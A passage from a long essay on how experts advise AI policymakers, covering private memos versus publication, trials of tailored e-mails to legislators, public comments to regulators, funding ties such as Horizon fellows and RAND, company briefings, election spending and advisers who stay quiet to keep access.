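The sentence is true, but a regulator who hears only that might write a four-week minimum into her rule even if two weeks would work nearly as well. For her decision, the most important qualification is that nobody tested the periods in between. If she were deciding whether to accept a passed test as proof of safety, the faults that testers missed would matter more. An adviser needs to know what she is deciding before he can choose which qualification to keep, so he has good reason to talk to her before writing anything.

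The memo's worst omission concerns the scoring, where a stricter definition shrinks the gap by more than a quarter. The writer might honestly leave this out as too technical, but leaving it out also helps his case. The regulator could discover the problem if she, or someone she trusts, could read the paper.

### Do legislators respond to tailored material?

*Partisan differences in the effects of economic evidence and local data* (Purtle, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) tested tailored e-mails on 6,509 state legislators, most of those in America. The e-mails were about child abuse and other early harms that lead to mental illness and addiction. Legislators in some states received figures for their own state and an estimate of what abuse cost its public services. Others received state or national figures without the costs. The subject line, message and linked one-page brief were tailored to each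 version.

| Share who opened the first e-mail | State figures and costs | National figures only |
|---|---|---|
| All legislators | 22.8% | 18.5% |
| Democrats | 28.4% | 19.3% |
| Republicans | 17.4% | 17.8% |

The e-mail with state figures but no costs did worse than either, with 14.9 per cent of legislators and only 11.3 per cent of Republicans opening it. In an earlier survey, legislators had called local data and economic evidence extremely important, and Republicans had been especially keen on both. An adviser who gave Republicans what they said they wanted would have gained nothing here.

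The legislators saw the subject line first, so the trial mainly tested whether mentioning economic impact there made them open the e-mail. The mention made no detectable difference to what they did next. About 3 per cent clicked through to the brief, whichever version they received, and 16 legislators asked to consult the researcher after the first e-mail. Purtle and colleagues advise putting the most important evidence in the e-mail itself.

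The results are also less certain than they would usually be with 6,509 legislators, because Purtle and colleagues assigned whole states to each version, and legislators from the same state tended to behave alike. By a rough calculation, the sample provided about as much information as 180 independent legislators would have. When the researchers accounted for the similarity within states, the effects on opening e-mails were no longer statistically significant. The difference between the parties comes from an analysis that did not account for it.

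The trial therefore gives only weak support for tailoring, and it didn't test whether anyone changed their mind. If each party gets a separate version, legislators may compare them, a risk the trial didn't measure. García Martínez's rule of giving every party the same message avoids this.

### The case for private advice

Segerie says about 70 per cent of CeSIA's work is private memos and letters, each for a single policymaker. Its website, which he describes as a showcase, doesn't show what the staff do from day to day. He guesses that perhaps 90 per cent of policy work inside administrations is similarly hard to see.

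One advantage of advising officials privately is timing. An adviser can send a note on the morning an official needs it, about the exact paragraph she is drafting. If he published the same note, he would have to explain the background to other readers and might reveal a draft she had shown him in confidence.

Officials can also ask franker questions in private. A regulator can't easily ask in public whether her draft rule makes sense, or admit that she doesn't know how companies test their models. If she asks an adviser she trusts, he learns what she has misunderstood and can correct it before it gets into the rule.

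Privacy also makes it easier for ministers and advisers to change position. A minister who has publicly rejected compulsory testing will look weak if he accepts it a month later, but nobody will notice if he changes his mind before announcing a position. An adviser can drop a bad proposal once an official explains why it would fail, without retracting a paper or disappointing supporters.

Public channels may not reach policymakers. Most of the senior policymakers Segerie works with in continental Europe don't treat Twitter as a serious source. When CeSIA studied its own LinkedIn posts, it found that the vast majority of likes came from people already in its community and only direct messages had reached policymakers. Likes are an imperfect measure, though, since a cautious official might read a post about AI risk without publicly liking it.

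### Who corrects a private memo?

The commenter on Segerie's post who works in French AI policy said that unseen work has "no correction loop", and thought this mattered all the more because so few people in the executive have influence. One organisation's poor work could lead officials to stop replying to every organisation, and the others might never learn why.

Segerie had already answered a broader version of the complaint, that inexperienced groups do harm when they play politics. He said that most of his post was about avoiding such harm by being useful to officials, and that CeSIA takes advice from people who understand politics. This addresses worries about CeSIA's manner better than worries about the content of its memos, because a tactful adviser can still be wrong about how an AI model works, and a political expert is unlikely to notice the mistake.

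Officials will catch some errors themselves. A civil servant knows whether her ministry has the legal power to do what a memo proposes. But she usually consults an AI researcher because she can't judge the technical claims, so she is most likely to miss technical errors.

The commenter wanted advisers to state their reasons openly, not to give less private advice. An official who has the reasoning can show it to another expert, who can correct any mistakes even if the memo stays private. But she may not do this if she trusts the adviser.

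### The case for publication

Publication brings in more people who might notice a mistake. If each reader has a 5 per cent chance of spotting a particular error, one official will almost certainly miss it, but there is a 92 per cent chance that at least one of 50 people reading separately will see it. Many policy papers never get 50 careful readers, though. Three specialists who each had a 30 per cent chance would catch the error about two times in three, so an adviser with little time might do better to find three good critics than a large audience.

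Publication also makes the advice available to people beyond the officials who would receive a private memo. One reader of Segerie's post, who wished that Germany had an organisation like CeSIA, asked for concrete proposals in a form that people there could give to their own policymakers. Publishing before a decision also gives opponents time to reply, which helps with what Cash and colleagues call legitimacy.

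Finally, publication creates a record that others can cite, and private advisers rely on such records, as Segerie does when he borrows wording from official documents. CeSIA also tells political advisers that backing AI red lines is safe, citing a public opinion poll in which French supporters outnumbered opponents nine to one. If everyone gave advice only in private, they would have much less to cite in their memos.

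### What two well-known publications achieved

The International AI Safety Report is probably the most authoritative test of open publication so far. The 2023 summit at Bletchley Park commissioned it, and Yoshua Bengio led its group of 96 experts, which included an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Rishi Bommasani, one of the 96, calls it the best summary of evidence available for AI policy.

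The report came out for the next major summit, in Paris in February 2025. J.D. Vance, who led the American delegation, told the audience he was there to talk about opportunity and said, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety". His predecessor, Kamala Harris, had said at Bletchley Park in 2023 that the United States would address the full range of AI risks, including threats to humanity as a whole. Although the evidence on AI risk was better organised by 2025, the American government was less interested in it, and the 2024 election seems to have influenced the government far more than the report did.

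The report may still have changed how officials think. It recorded broad agreement that people should judge openly released AI models by their marginal risk, meaning the danger they add beyond what people could already do without them. This would be conceptual use, which is hard to trace even when advice is public, because an official can use an idea for years without remembering where she got it.

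*AI 2027* reached a much larger audience, with over a million readers in its first few weeks, including Vance. Ross Douthat interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its writers, for the New York Times in May 2025 (*An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*). Within days, Douthat also interviewed Vance in Rome (*JD Vance on his faith and Trump's most controversial policies*).

The blogger thezvi, in *AI #117*, called Vance's thoughts on AI "remarkably good", but readers disagreed about how much the scenario had achieved. One complained that Vance still thought a pause in AI development might help China win an arms race. Another replied that a single piece of writing had achieved an immensely good result if a vice-president was even mentioning a pause because AI might escape human control.

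Vance sounded warier of AI more than a year later. Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026) quotes him on the "really, really weird spiritual dark energy" around some AI practices and contrasts this with the administration's support for deregulation. But his unease is weak evidence that *AI 2027* influenced him, because it was partly about people treating AI as if it were a person, which is not the danger the scenario describes.

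*AI 2027* is also a poor example of unshaped research reaching a leader, because its main text is a story with a good ending and a bad one, and the supporting research is on separate pages. One advocate argued that it works as an advocacy document whatever its writers intended, because a White House official can picture himself taking the actions in the good ending. An admirer thought it had already reached most of the people who would come across it on their own. He wanted Kokotajlo to spend more time meeting the 100 to 1,000 most important people and finding arguments to suit each of them.

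The scenario attracted criticism of the kind that private memos don't receive. On a podcast published by Lawfare, an American outlet that covers law and national security, the host joked that Kokotajlo had enjoyed having the whole AI community probe his ideas. Kokotajlo had come back with another scenario, in which the United States and China agree to be very open about their AI research. He and his colleagues call this method "scenario scrutiny". They test a policy by describing in detail how it might work in practice, which lets critics point to the specific steps they find unrealistic.

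### What people send to regulators

Most published advice is not read by a vice-president, and a public comment is a more typical example. American agencies ask for comments on the rules they are considering, and anyone may reply. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, studied the evidence in these comments. They found 40 requests for comment on AI, from ten federal agencies, that had led to some government response, such as a report or guidance.

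The requests drew 13,698 comments. The researchers excluded comments under two pages, most of which came from individuals, and removed duplicates from mass campaigns. This left 2,664 comments, so the results describe organisations much better than the general public. The researchers used an AI model to extract the citations, checked its accuracy against comments they had labelled by hand, and compared types of commenter after adjusting for comment length.

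Companies cited less than any other kind of organisation. In texts of equal length, universities and civil society groups included well over twice as many citations as companies, and trade associations included 1.7 times as many. Universities cited about eight times as much research as companies, which relied mainly on websites. Trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as the companies they tend to represent, so companies may be leaving the legal arguments to them.

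These results count against the fear that AI companies will use open consultations to overwhelm regulators with technical evidence nobody else can match. But the researchers didn't examine what the websites contained. A company's technical report on its own site could count as a website, so companies may have supplied more technical material than the figures suggest.

Just over half of the 779 commenters in this part of the analysis cited their own work at least once, but 38 of them accounted for 55 per cent of these citations. Those 38 were 13 civil society groups, 10 companies, 9 universities and 6 trade associations. A regulator who wants to know whether a comment reflects a wide range of evidence should therefore check who wrote its sources, and shouldn't assume that only companies promote their own work.

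About 42 per cent of the research citations were to preprints, and all types of commenter cited them at similar rates after adjustment for differences between organisations. Preprints let researchers publish in time for a decision, which removes one of the main advantages of a private memo, but regulators then see the work before peer reviewers have checked it.

Tran and colleagues suggest that civil society groups acted as honest brokers, because they cited many kinds of source, and that companies acted as issue advocates. The data can't show this, because the researchers did not record which policies each comment supported, and a campaign group can cite many kinds of source in favour of a single law. They more reasonably describe their measures as indicators of whether a commenter might widen the choice of policies.

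Supplying evidence does not prove influence either. Many of the requests have not yet led to a rule, so the researchers had no outcome to measure. They cite a study of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often mentioned comments they had rejected, partly to make the rule easier to defend in court. Measuring influence by citations in official documents, as Segerie does, may therefore overstate it. Other studies the researchers cite found that businesses had disproportionate influence on final rules. If this is also true of AI, regulators may listen most to the organisations that put the least evidence in writing.

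A consultation can also be formally open but give the public little real chance to shape the policy. In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) compared AI consultations in the United States, Australia and Colombia, which drew 326, 510 and 73 responses respectively. Colombia's science ministry gave people just over a week to reply, and more than half of those who did were academics. The ministry published its final plan six days after the deadline, with the draft's structure and content intact.

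Australia did better. It allowed two months for replies, held public meetings and published a report explaining how the government would respond. It also set up a temporary expert group after people asked for specialist oversight. Aaronson and Moreno still conclude that none of the three governments was really responsive, which seems harsh on Australia. But their comparison suggests that equal access requires more than a public web page, because people with little time or knowledge of government are unlikely to find one.

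### Why Miles Brundage left OpenAI

In October 2024, Miles Brundage explained in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* why he was giving up unusually good private access to decision-makers. He had spent more than six years at OpenAI, and in his last job there he advised its executives and board on whether the company and the world were ready for AGI.

He wanted more freedom to publish. OpenAI had become so prominent, and reviewed its staff's work from so many angles, that he found it hard to publish on all the subjects he cared about. He thought it reasonable for companies to set some limits and had helped write OpenAI's, but they had become too restrictive for him. He also wanted to be less biased, and accepted that people were right to question policy ideas from industry. He had also already told the executives and the board much of what he thought the company needed to do. He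 said it was hard to rank these reasons.

Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board, had trouble over published research before Brundage did, according to Fortune (2024). Sam Altman, the chief executive, criticised her for co-writing a safety paper that implicitly criticised the company.

Brundage expected to lose access to some information about the newest systems by leaving, but he thought enough was public to support his case that AI was advancing quickly. He hoped leaving would make people take this claim more seriously, because they often dismiss it as hype when it comes from companies.

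Brundage's experience shows that an adviser can run out of new things to tell the same few people. It doesn't show that private advice fails, because he had years to give his advice before he left OpenAI, and he still encouraged most people to consider working there. Advisers to governments can also have more control over what they publish if they work for independent organisations. OpenAI could limit what Brundage published, whereas CeSIA largely decides for itself which memos to keep private.

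### A public statement that any official could use

Bommasani's proposal for NeurIPS would give officials an alternative to asking whichever expert they know. Researchers already produce plenty of evidence. They submitted more than 25,000 papers to the 2025 conference, and the International AI Safety Report summarises the evidence. But Bommasani, writing before the UN created its scientific panel, argued that no established body was trying to work out what AI scientists could agree on.

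He would start with technical questions that hold up policy. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires companies with the most powerful models to test them with methods "reflecting the state of the art", but scientists have not agreed which methods qualify. If they agreed on a list, a regulator could cite it. Scientists also disagree about whether laws should use computing power to decide which models to cover, and California's legislators had to settle that question without a consensus.

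Bommasani suggests trying the idea on a small scale. NeurIPS could set up a working group that meets throughout the year, accept papers on AI policy in a special track for one year, or hold debates and survey researchers before and after the conference. He expects some researchers to object that policy is outside the conference's scope, and others to object that researchers disagree too much. He replies that NeurIPS already accepts papers on policy, and that climate scientists also disagreed fiercely before the IPCC helped them find points of agreement. People who disagree about how dangerous AI is may still agree on how to measure the danger.

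A more serious difficulty is that IPCC reports, as Bommasani acknowledges, tend to concentrate on outcomes that scientists can estimate with some confidence, and may play down extreme ones. AI experts also disagree most about extreme risks. An official who relied only on consensus statements might therefore hear least about the dangers that worry Hinton and Bengio. The IPCC does try to report disagreement by using standard terms for likelihood and recording dissent, and an AI version would need to do at least as much.

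The IPCC also shapes its findings for policymakers in the open. Each report includes a summary for policymakers, which governments edit line by line, but scientists can veto any change that misrepresents the consensus. Officials get a text they can use, and anyone can compare it with the full report. The process is much too slow for a ministry that needs an answer this week, but individual advisers can borrow parts of it.

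### Ways to combine them

The easiest practice to borrow is publishing the analysis and tailoring only the note. In the invented study, the researcher would put the full paper online, including the stricter scoring, and send the regulator two pages on her rule. Other experts could check the facts without seeing her draft, but they still couldn't tell whether he had told her about the study that found no benefit from extra time. So the note should name the best evidence against its advice, which takes only a sentence or two.

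Another rule is to write only memos that one could defend in public. This would discourage an adviser from promising different things to different parties or leaving out an inconvenient study. But the adviser decides for himself what he could defend, and he won't catch mistakes he believes are correct. The rule works better when he has reason to expect that outsiders will one day read the memo. Tran and colleagues used America's freedom of information law to request 146 comments that agencies had not posted online, and a journalist might request a memo the same way.

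Confidential review deals with honest mistakes more directly. An adviser can remove the details of an official's draft and ask a few specialists, preferably including one who dislikes the policy, to check the technical claims. This takes a day or two and doesn't embarrass the official. It would answer much of the commenter's complaint about CeSIA's kind of work if the reviewers are willing to bluntly criticize a friend's memo.

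An adviser and an official could also agree at the start to publish the memo a year or two after the decision. Publication would come too late to improve that decision, but poor advice would eventually damage the adviser's reputation. Some officials would refuse, and some advisers would write more blandly if they knew the memo would be published. The arrangement would be unsuitable for memos about security weaknesses that haven't been fixed.

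How open an adviser should be depends partly on what the official can judge for herself. She can assess advice about which clause to amend or which colleague to talk to first as well as anyone, so little is lost by keeping it private. But she probably can't check a claim about how an AI system behaves, so the adviser should publish the evidence or at least show it to people who can check it.

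## When do money, company ties and closeness to power weaken advice?

An official who can't check a technical claim will often ask who pays the person making it. The question is sensible, but the answer is easy to misuse. Critics of AI advisers tend to show that a payment exists, then treat it as proof that the donor shaped a policy and that this harmed the public, though each of those claims needs its own evidence.

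### Fellows whose salaries come from outside

*The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) describes Politico's finding that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy is a charitable funder backed mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has long supported the effective altruism movement, and many of its members fear that AI could cause a catastrophe. Chuck Schumer, who then led the Senate's work on AI, relied on three senators from both parties, and each had one of these fellows. A fourth senator, Richard Blumenthal, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI.

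Critics thought the fellows would draw Congress's attention towards distant dangers and away from rules that would restrict companies now. They also pointed to the funder's ties to those companies. The Chronicle of Philanthropy notes that Open Philanthropy was an early backer of OpenAI. Moskovitz also invested in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021.

Much of the criticism concerned the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that trains AI and biotechnology specialists and helps them find placements. Horizon answers that it takes no policy positions, has many donors and does not screen applicants for their opinions. It also says that the host office decides what a fellow works on. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic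 ones.

The known cases are better evidence of contact than of influence. Blumenthal was proposing licences for AI developers, which are a form of regulation. If his fellow did affect the plan, critics could hardly call it a distraction from regulating developers, and would have to argue that licences help large companies by keeping out small ones. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, hosted a Horizon fellow and in August 2025 introduced a bill to give American customers priority over foreign ones for the most advanced chips. His office did not respond when the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped. Many national security conservatives already wanted tighter limits on chips for China, so Banks might well have introduced the bill anyway.

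Horizon's reply is incomplete because a donor can affect what Congress hears without giving anyone instructions. Suppose 300 of 1,000 qualified people think catastrophe is the most important AI issue. News of the fellowship travels mostly through their networks, so 30 per cent of them apply, compared with 10 per cent of the others. That makes 90 applicants who hold this view and 70 who don't. Even if fellows were chosen by lottery, about 56 per cent of them would be expected to hold the view, compared with 30 per cent of all qualified people. The real fellows seem to be more varied than critics suggest. A person close to Horizon told the Examiner that their views differ widely, and some have published essays against the more apocalyptic arguments.

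What these offices would have had without the fellows also matters. According to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, company briefings fill the gap when Congress lacks its own expertise. A slightly biased fellow who works for the senator full-time may still be better than relying on those briefings.

The fellowships have continued despite the criticism. Horizon was recruiting fellows for 2027 in the summer of 2026, and Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) tells students that they would join more than 100 other fellows and alumni. TechCongress, a separate program founded by a former House staffer, has placed 140 technologists in congressional offices, according to Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026). The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, now trains conservative staff in AI policy.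 Some people still object to the fellowships' links with the technology industry, but Congress has more than one source of fellows.

### RAND and President Biden's order

The evidence of influence is much stronger for RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI. Its fourth section required companies to tell the government about their training and safety tests for "dual-use foundation models" (very capable general-purpose models). Shortly before the signing, Jason Matheny, RAND's chief executive and the founder of the research centre CSET, told colleagues that RAND's analyses had "informed" an executive action due the following week.

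Senator Ted Cruz pursued the matter in a letter to Matheny, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024). He cited Politico's report that RAND staff had given the White House substantial written drafts, particularly for the fourth section. A RAND spokesperson had described RAND's contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions. Cruz added that the order included all six recommendations a RAND official had made to Congress on 19 September 2023.

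RAND therefore had access, the text matched its advice, and its own chief executive confirmed a role. The six matches are weaker evidence than they look, because the official testified only six weeks before Biden signed. The White House probably had a draft by then, and RAND may have recommended things it knew the draft already contained. RAND and its critics disagree mainly about how much it contributed.

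Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records that the funder gave RAND $5.5 million and then, in October 2023, another $10.5 million, both to be spent at Matheny's discretion. In explaining the smaller gift, Open Philanthropy said that Matheny's earlier work, including his time in the White House, had impressed it. It already knew his opinions, so he would probably have given similar advice without the money. The gifts may have mattered more by helping RAND train and employ people who knew the subject. This is close to Hall and Deardorff's idea of lobbying as a subsidy, except that the donor subsidised an adviser rather than a legislator.

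None of this shows that the advice was bad. Cruz claimed that the order protected established AI companies, and noted that Matheny was one of five members of the trust that oversees Anthropic. But the reporting duties applied to companies developing the most capable models, including Anthropic, and not to start-ups that trained no such model. His letter also described the order as part of a plan to censor Americans, which the drafting history does not support. His point about Matheny's two positions is stronger. Even if every line of RAND's drafts was sound, the officials reading them ought to have known that RAND's head helped to oversee a company the order would cover.

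Critics have made a similar case about Ben Buchanan, whom Matheny brought into the White House from CSET in 2021 and who helped design the limits on chip exports. CSET had received $97 million from Open Philanthropy over three years. According to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), Georgetown University kept paying Buchanan's salary and the government reimbursed the university every month, so taxpayers bore the cost. Buchanan said he followed every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. The Examiner acknowledges that donors often choose people who already agree with them, and that Buchanan's ties don't prove donors dictated his opinions.

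An arrangement in the White House science office is harder to defend. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) describes how the charitable initiative of Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, indirectly paid the salaries of some of the office's staff. Schmidt had invested heavily in AI companies. Whether or not those staff favoured his interests, he was helping to pay people who worked on public policy in his own field.

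### When companies do the briefing

AI companies can tell officials what their unreleased models can do, which no think tank can match. In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each gave staff of the House Homeland Security Committee a classified briefing on how well their models can hack. Anthropic had not released its model to the public because the model could quickly find and exploit serious security flaws. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* reports that OpenAI briefed several other committees and the White House the same week, and that Anthropic called its briefing part of its regular contact with Congress. Andrew Garbarino, the committee's Republican chair, said such meetings help Congress ask the right questions.

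The staff could hardly have refused the briefings, because they oversee the protection of power stations and water systems, and two companies had tools that might be used to attack those facilities. Nothing in the public record shows that either briefing changed the committee's position on a bill. But a company can influence a committee without saying anything untrue. If it spends an hour on foreign hackers, the staff will probably write questions about them and fewer about how the company tests its models. An aide also can't show classified slides to an outside expert who lacks a security clearance, so she loses the easiest way to find out what the company left out.

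Regulatory capture occurs when policy comes to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that capture is especially likely where technology changes quickly, companies know more than regulators, and a few companies hold most of the resources. It can happen without bribery, because policymakers who recognise that they lack knowledge turn to people who have it, and those people have their own interests in the policy.

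Legislators are better placed when they can see the evidence of a danger for themselves and don't have to trust a company's summary of it. The Homeland Security members also attended a session on models whose safety limits users had removed, and saw how such a model could help someone plan a school shooting or a bombing. August Pfluger, a Texas Republican, said afterward that AI needed guardrails.

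Anthropic has been accused of using its influence to promote rules, though the usual complaint is that companies use it to avoid them. In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture by frightening people, and blamed it for a rush of state laws that he said would hurt start-ups. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that start-ups were among its most important customers and that California's SB 53, which it had supported, spared smaller companies.

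The text of SB 53 mostly supports Amodei. Because its main duties fall only on companies with large revenues, the law does little to protect Anthropic from start-ups. It may still give Anthropic a small advantage over large rivals, since a company that already publishes its safety practices has less to change. That would not be capture if the public also gains from the disclosures. Sacks would have a stronger case against a licensing scheme with high fixed costs that only large companies could afford.

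Another argument against Sacks is historical. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) claims that technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules to keep out competitors and have more often exploited existing ones. It still opposes a central AI regulator, partly because doctors, lawyers, universities and media companies would press the regulator to protect them from AI. If that is right, an official who guards only against AI companies will miss some of the people trying to capture her agency.

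### Election money

Companies and their investors also try to influence who gets elected. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) describes Leading the Future, a political committee whose donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman. It backs candidates in both parties who want a single national approach to AI regulation. Public First, a rival committee, supports candidates who favour stricter oversight. The table compares these sums with the grants and lobbying budgets. The lobbying figures cover all subjects, not only AI.

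| Money | Amount |
|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's gifts to RAND, 2023 | $16 million |
| Gifts to Horizon from Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, 2023 | $11.8 million |
| Lobbying by Anthropic and OpenAI together, 2025 | $6 million |
| Lobbying by Google, 2025 | $16.5 million |
| Lobbying by Meta, 2025 | $26 million |
| Leading the Future's planned spending on the 2026 elections | Up to $125 million |
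| Anthropic's pledge to Public First | $20 million |

Leading the Future's advertisements are mostly about the economy and immigration, and some don't mention AI. A candidate could win with the committee's help without voters learning anything about his views on AI. He would have an obvious reason to take its donors' calls, but there is still no evidence that he does. The Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that the incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies. They also cite an exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. Politicians who believe that poll have a reason to regulate AI even if their donors object.

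The spending more clearly harms researchers' credibility. Since Anthropic pays for campaigns for stricter rules, an official may wonder whether an independent researcher who wants the same rules is really independent. Crozier (2026) accuses several organisations of not being independent in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*. If the official believes this, a warning from such a group adds little to Anthropic's own, for the same reason that a second warning from one movement added almost nothing in the example based on Morris's model. The same suspicion can fall on people who want lighter rules. Jacobin's *The "Moderate" Think Tank Pushing Dems to Loosen AI Rules* (2026) reports that the Searchlight Institute, which urges Democrats to regulate AI less, had an undisclosed board that included a donor with a stake in Nvidia.

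### Advisers with one patron

An adviser can also be too close to a single politician. During the Second World War, Winston Churchill relied on his friend Frederick Lindemann, an Oxford physicist, for scientific advice. In March 1942 Lindemann told him that bombing could make about a third of the German population homeless. Two other government scientists, Henry Tizard and Patrick Blackett, thought the estimate was several times too high. They found the error in time and were later proved right, but neither had much influence with Churchill.

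Lindemann may not have caused the bombing, because the air force had received orders to attack the morale of German civilians about six weeks before he gave Churchill his figures. The figures may mainly have helped Churchill defend a campaign that had already begun, which would make this a strategic use of research. People often cite the episode instead as a warning against relying on one scientist.

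Lindemann lost his influence on policy when Churchill lost the 1945 election, and regained it when Churchill returned to office. Biden's AI advisers similarly lost influence when Biden left office in January 2025. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. According to Pirate Wires, most of Biden's senior AI advisers went to universities and think tanks, and some joined AI companies.

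Advisers from the previous government had less success keeping their access to the White House than their ideas had in gaining acceptance there. The Trump administration began to treat advanced models as a security risk when Anthropic's Mythos model proved good at hacking. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give the model to about 120 companies instead of 50. Mythos's capabilities did more to change the administration's mind than those advisers could have done.

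By May 2026 officials had drafted an order on AI and cybersecurity that would have let the government examine leading models for up to 90 days before release, if companies agreed. Trump withdrew it on the day he was due to sign it. Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and David Sacks had each spoken to him since the previous evening, according to a Washington Post report cited by Tech Policy Press. Trump told reporters that he disliked parts of the order and did not want to endanger America's lead over China, according to Gizmodo.

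The timing is good evidence that the calls mattered, although Trump may already have had doubts. It doesn't show that they did harm. An article in Lawfare objected that the scheme would add little security, that the government might lack the staff to examine so many models, and that officials could favour some companies by choosing which "trusted partners" saw a model early. Someone who accepts these objections would be glad that Trump took the calls. But Trump called the order a "blocker", and Tech Policy Press argues that the leaked draft did not support that description. If he misunderstood the order, the process served him badly even if dropping it was right. He later signed a version that cut the review period to 30 days at most, so the officials who wrote the draft kept part of what they wanted.

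Companies run the same risk as other advisers when they depend on one patron. Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, had built a close relationship with Trump before the administration allowed the company to sell its H200 chips to China. After the 2026 election, with Democrats promising to investigate those sales, Nvidia looked for Democratic lobbyists. Jay Obernolte, the Republican whom IBM and its allies had courted in 2024, has also lost some of his power over AI bills. Lau and colleagues report that his Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, was revising their bill on frontier models and might go ahead without him. Her version would leave stricter state laws in place and make companies report more safety incidents. An adviser who had worked only with Obernolte would now have little say in her version.

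### Keeping quiet to keep access

An adviser who fears losing access may hold back advice even if nobody asks him to. The commenter on Segerie's post who works in French AI policy worried that such caution could slow action on AI. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, has made the related charge that many institutions in effective altruism would not fund public campaigns for a pause because they feared losing influence with AI companies.

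The Trump administration has given advisers in Washington another reason for caution. A person familiar with the May calls dismissed the draft order as "just something doomers wanted". *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, September 2026) describes the administration's attacks on the movement for promoting AI "doom", which critics saw as a distraction from the public's own worries. A researcher who hopes to advise this White House may talk about Chinese hackers instead of extinction, because talk of extinction might end the conversation.

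His caution also makes his silence harder for an official to interpret. Suppose he finds a serious flaw in 30 of every 100 drafts she shows him. If he always tells her, she can take his silence on the other 70 as approval. If he mentions only half the flaws, he will be silent about 85 drafts, and she will probably treat them all as sound, although 15 are flawed.

Advisers who hold back usually say they are waiting for the right time. The "useful assistant" Segerie describes plans to speak frankly once an official trusts him, and Segerie says that some insiders do talk about extinction. Waiting is reasonable if the frank conversation takes place. But an adviser has more to lose as the relationship grows, so he may find it harder to speak after two years than after two months. He could guard against this by deciding in advance what he will say and when, and telling a colleague.

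Nobody knows how common this kind of silence is. Advisers rarely admit to it, and an outsider can't tell a researcher who is hiding a fear from one who doesn't have it. Officials can reduce the problem by asking every adviser for the strongest objection to a draft. An adviser risks less by answering that question than by volunteering the criticism, because the official asked for it.

### Which remedies work?

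Disclosure is the easiest remedy, and officials should insist on it, but it has limits. In Crawford and Sobel's model, the regulator knows exactly how biased her adviser is, but his bias still prevents him from conveying some detail, and she can't recover it. Disclosures also often name only an intermediary. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which draws on tax filings, lists gifts to Horizon in 2024 of $7.5 million from the National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million from Vanguard Charitable. Both run donor-advised funds, in which a donor gives money to a charity and then recommends where the charity should send it. The filings name these two charities but not the original donors. Horizon could settle many doubts by naming the people behind its largest gifts, if they agreed.

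Moskovitz has dealt with his own conflict more directly. In 2025 he moved his stake in Anthropic, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity. He no longer gains personally if Anthropic does well, but the charity now has more to spend if it does, so the move only partly answers the objection.

Having several funders helps an organisation survive the loss of one, but it makes the advice more independent only if the funders want different things. Five donors from the same movement might all leave over the same report, and an organisation that knows this will be nearly as cautious as one with a single donor. A think tank funded by a safety charity, a government research agency and a conservative foundation can more easily risk annoying one of them.

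Contacts in both parties are useful for similar reasons. In November 2026 House members from both parties started a caucus on AI safety and innovation. It has more than two dozen members, and one of its three chairs is a Republican. An adviser who helps such a group will still know people in the majority after most elections. The adviser will also find it harder to tell each side what it wants to hear, because the members talk to one another.

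Staff can carry relationships from one job to the next. Two-thirds of TechCongress's graduates have moved into public service or non-profits, and one who began in the office of the Speaker of the House later worked on AI at the Commerce Department. Permanent officials usually offer more continuity than political appointees, but the Trump administration has shown that a president can remove them too. The Brennan Center reports that the government's civilian cybersecurity agency has lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials. This is one of the agencies that must now organise the testing of AI models.

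Congress could employ some of the experts itself. From 1972 it had an Office of Technology Assessment, which wrote about 750 reports in 23 years under a board of twelve legislators split evenly between the two parties. A similar office today would not sell chips or rely on donors. Its permanent staff could hold security clearances, sit in on company briefings and tell legislators what the company had left out. The original office cost $22 million a year when it closed. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation told Transformer that a modern equivalent would need about $100 million, less than Leading the Future planned to spend on one election.

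But a balanced board did not save the office, which Congress abolished in the 1990s when Newt Gingrich was cutting the size of government. A body with a narrow technical job may be safer. The Biden administration's AI safety institute survived under Trump as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes a bipartisan spending package that allowed the center up to $10 million. It survived partly by changing its name and emphasis, which may also be a form of self-censorship.

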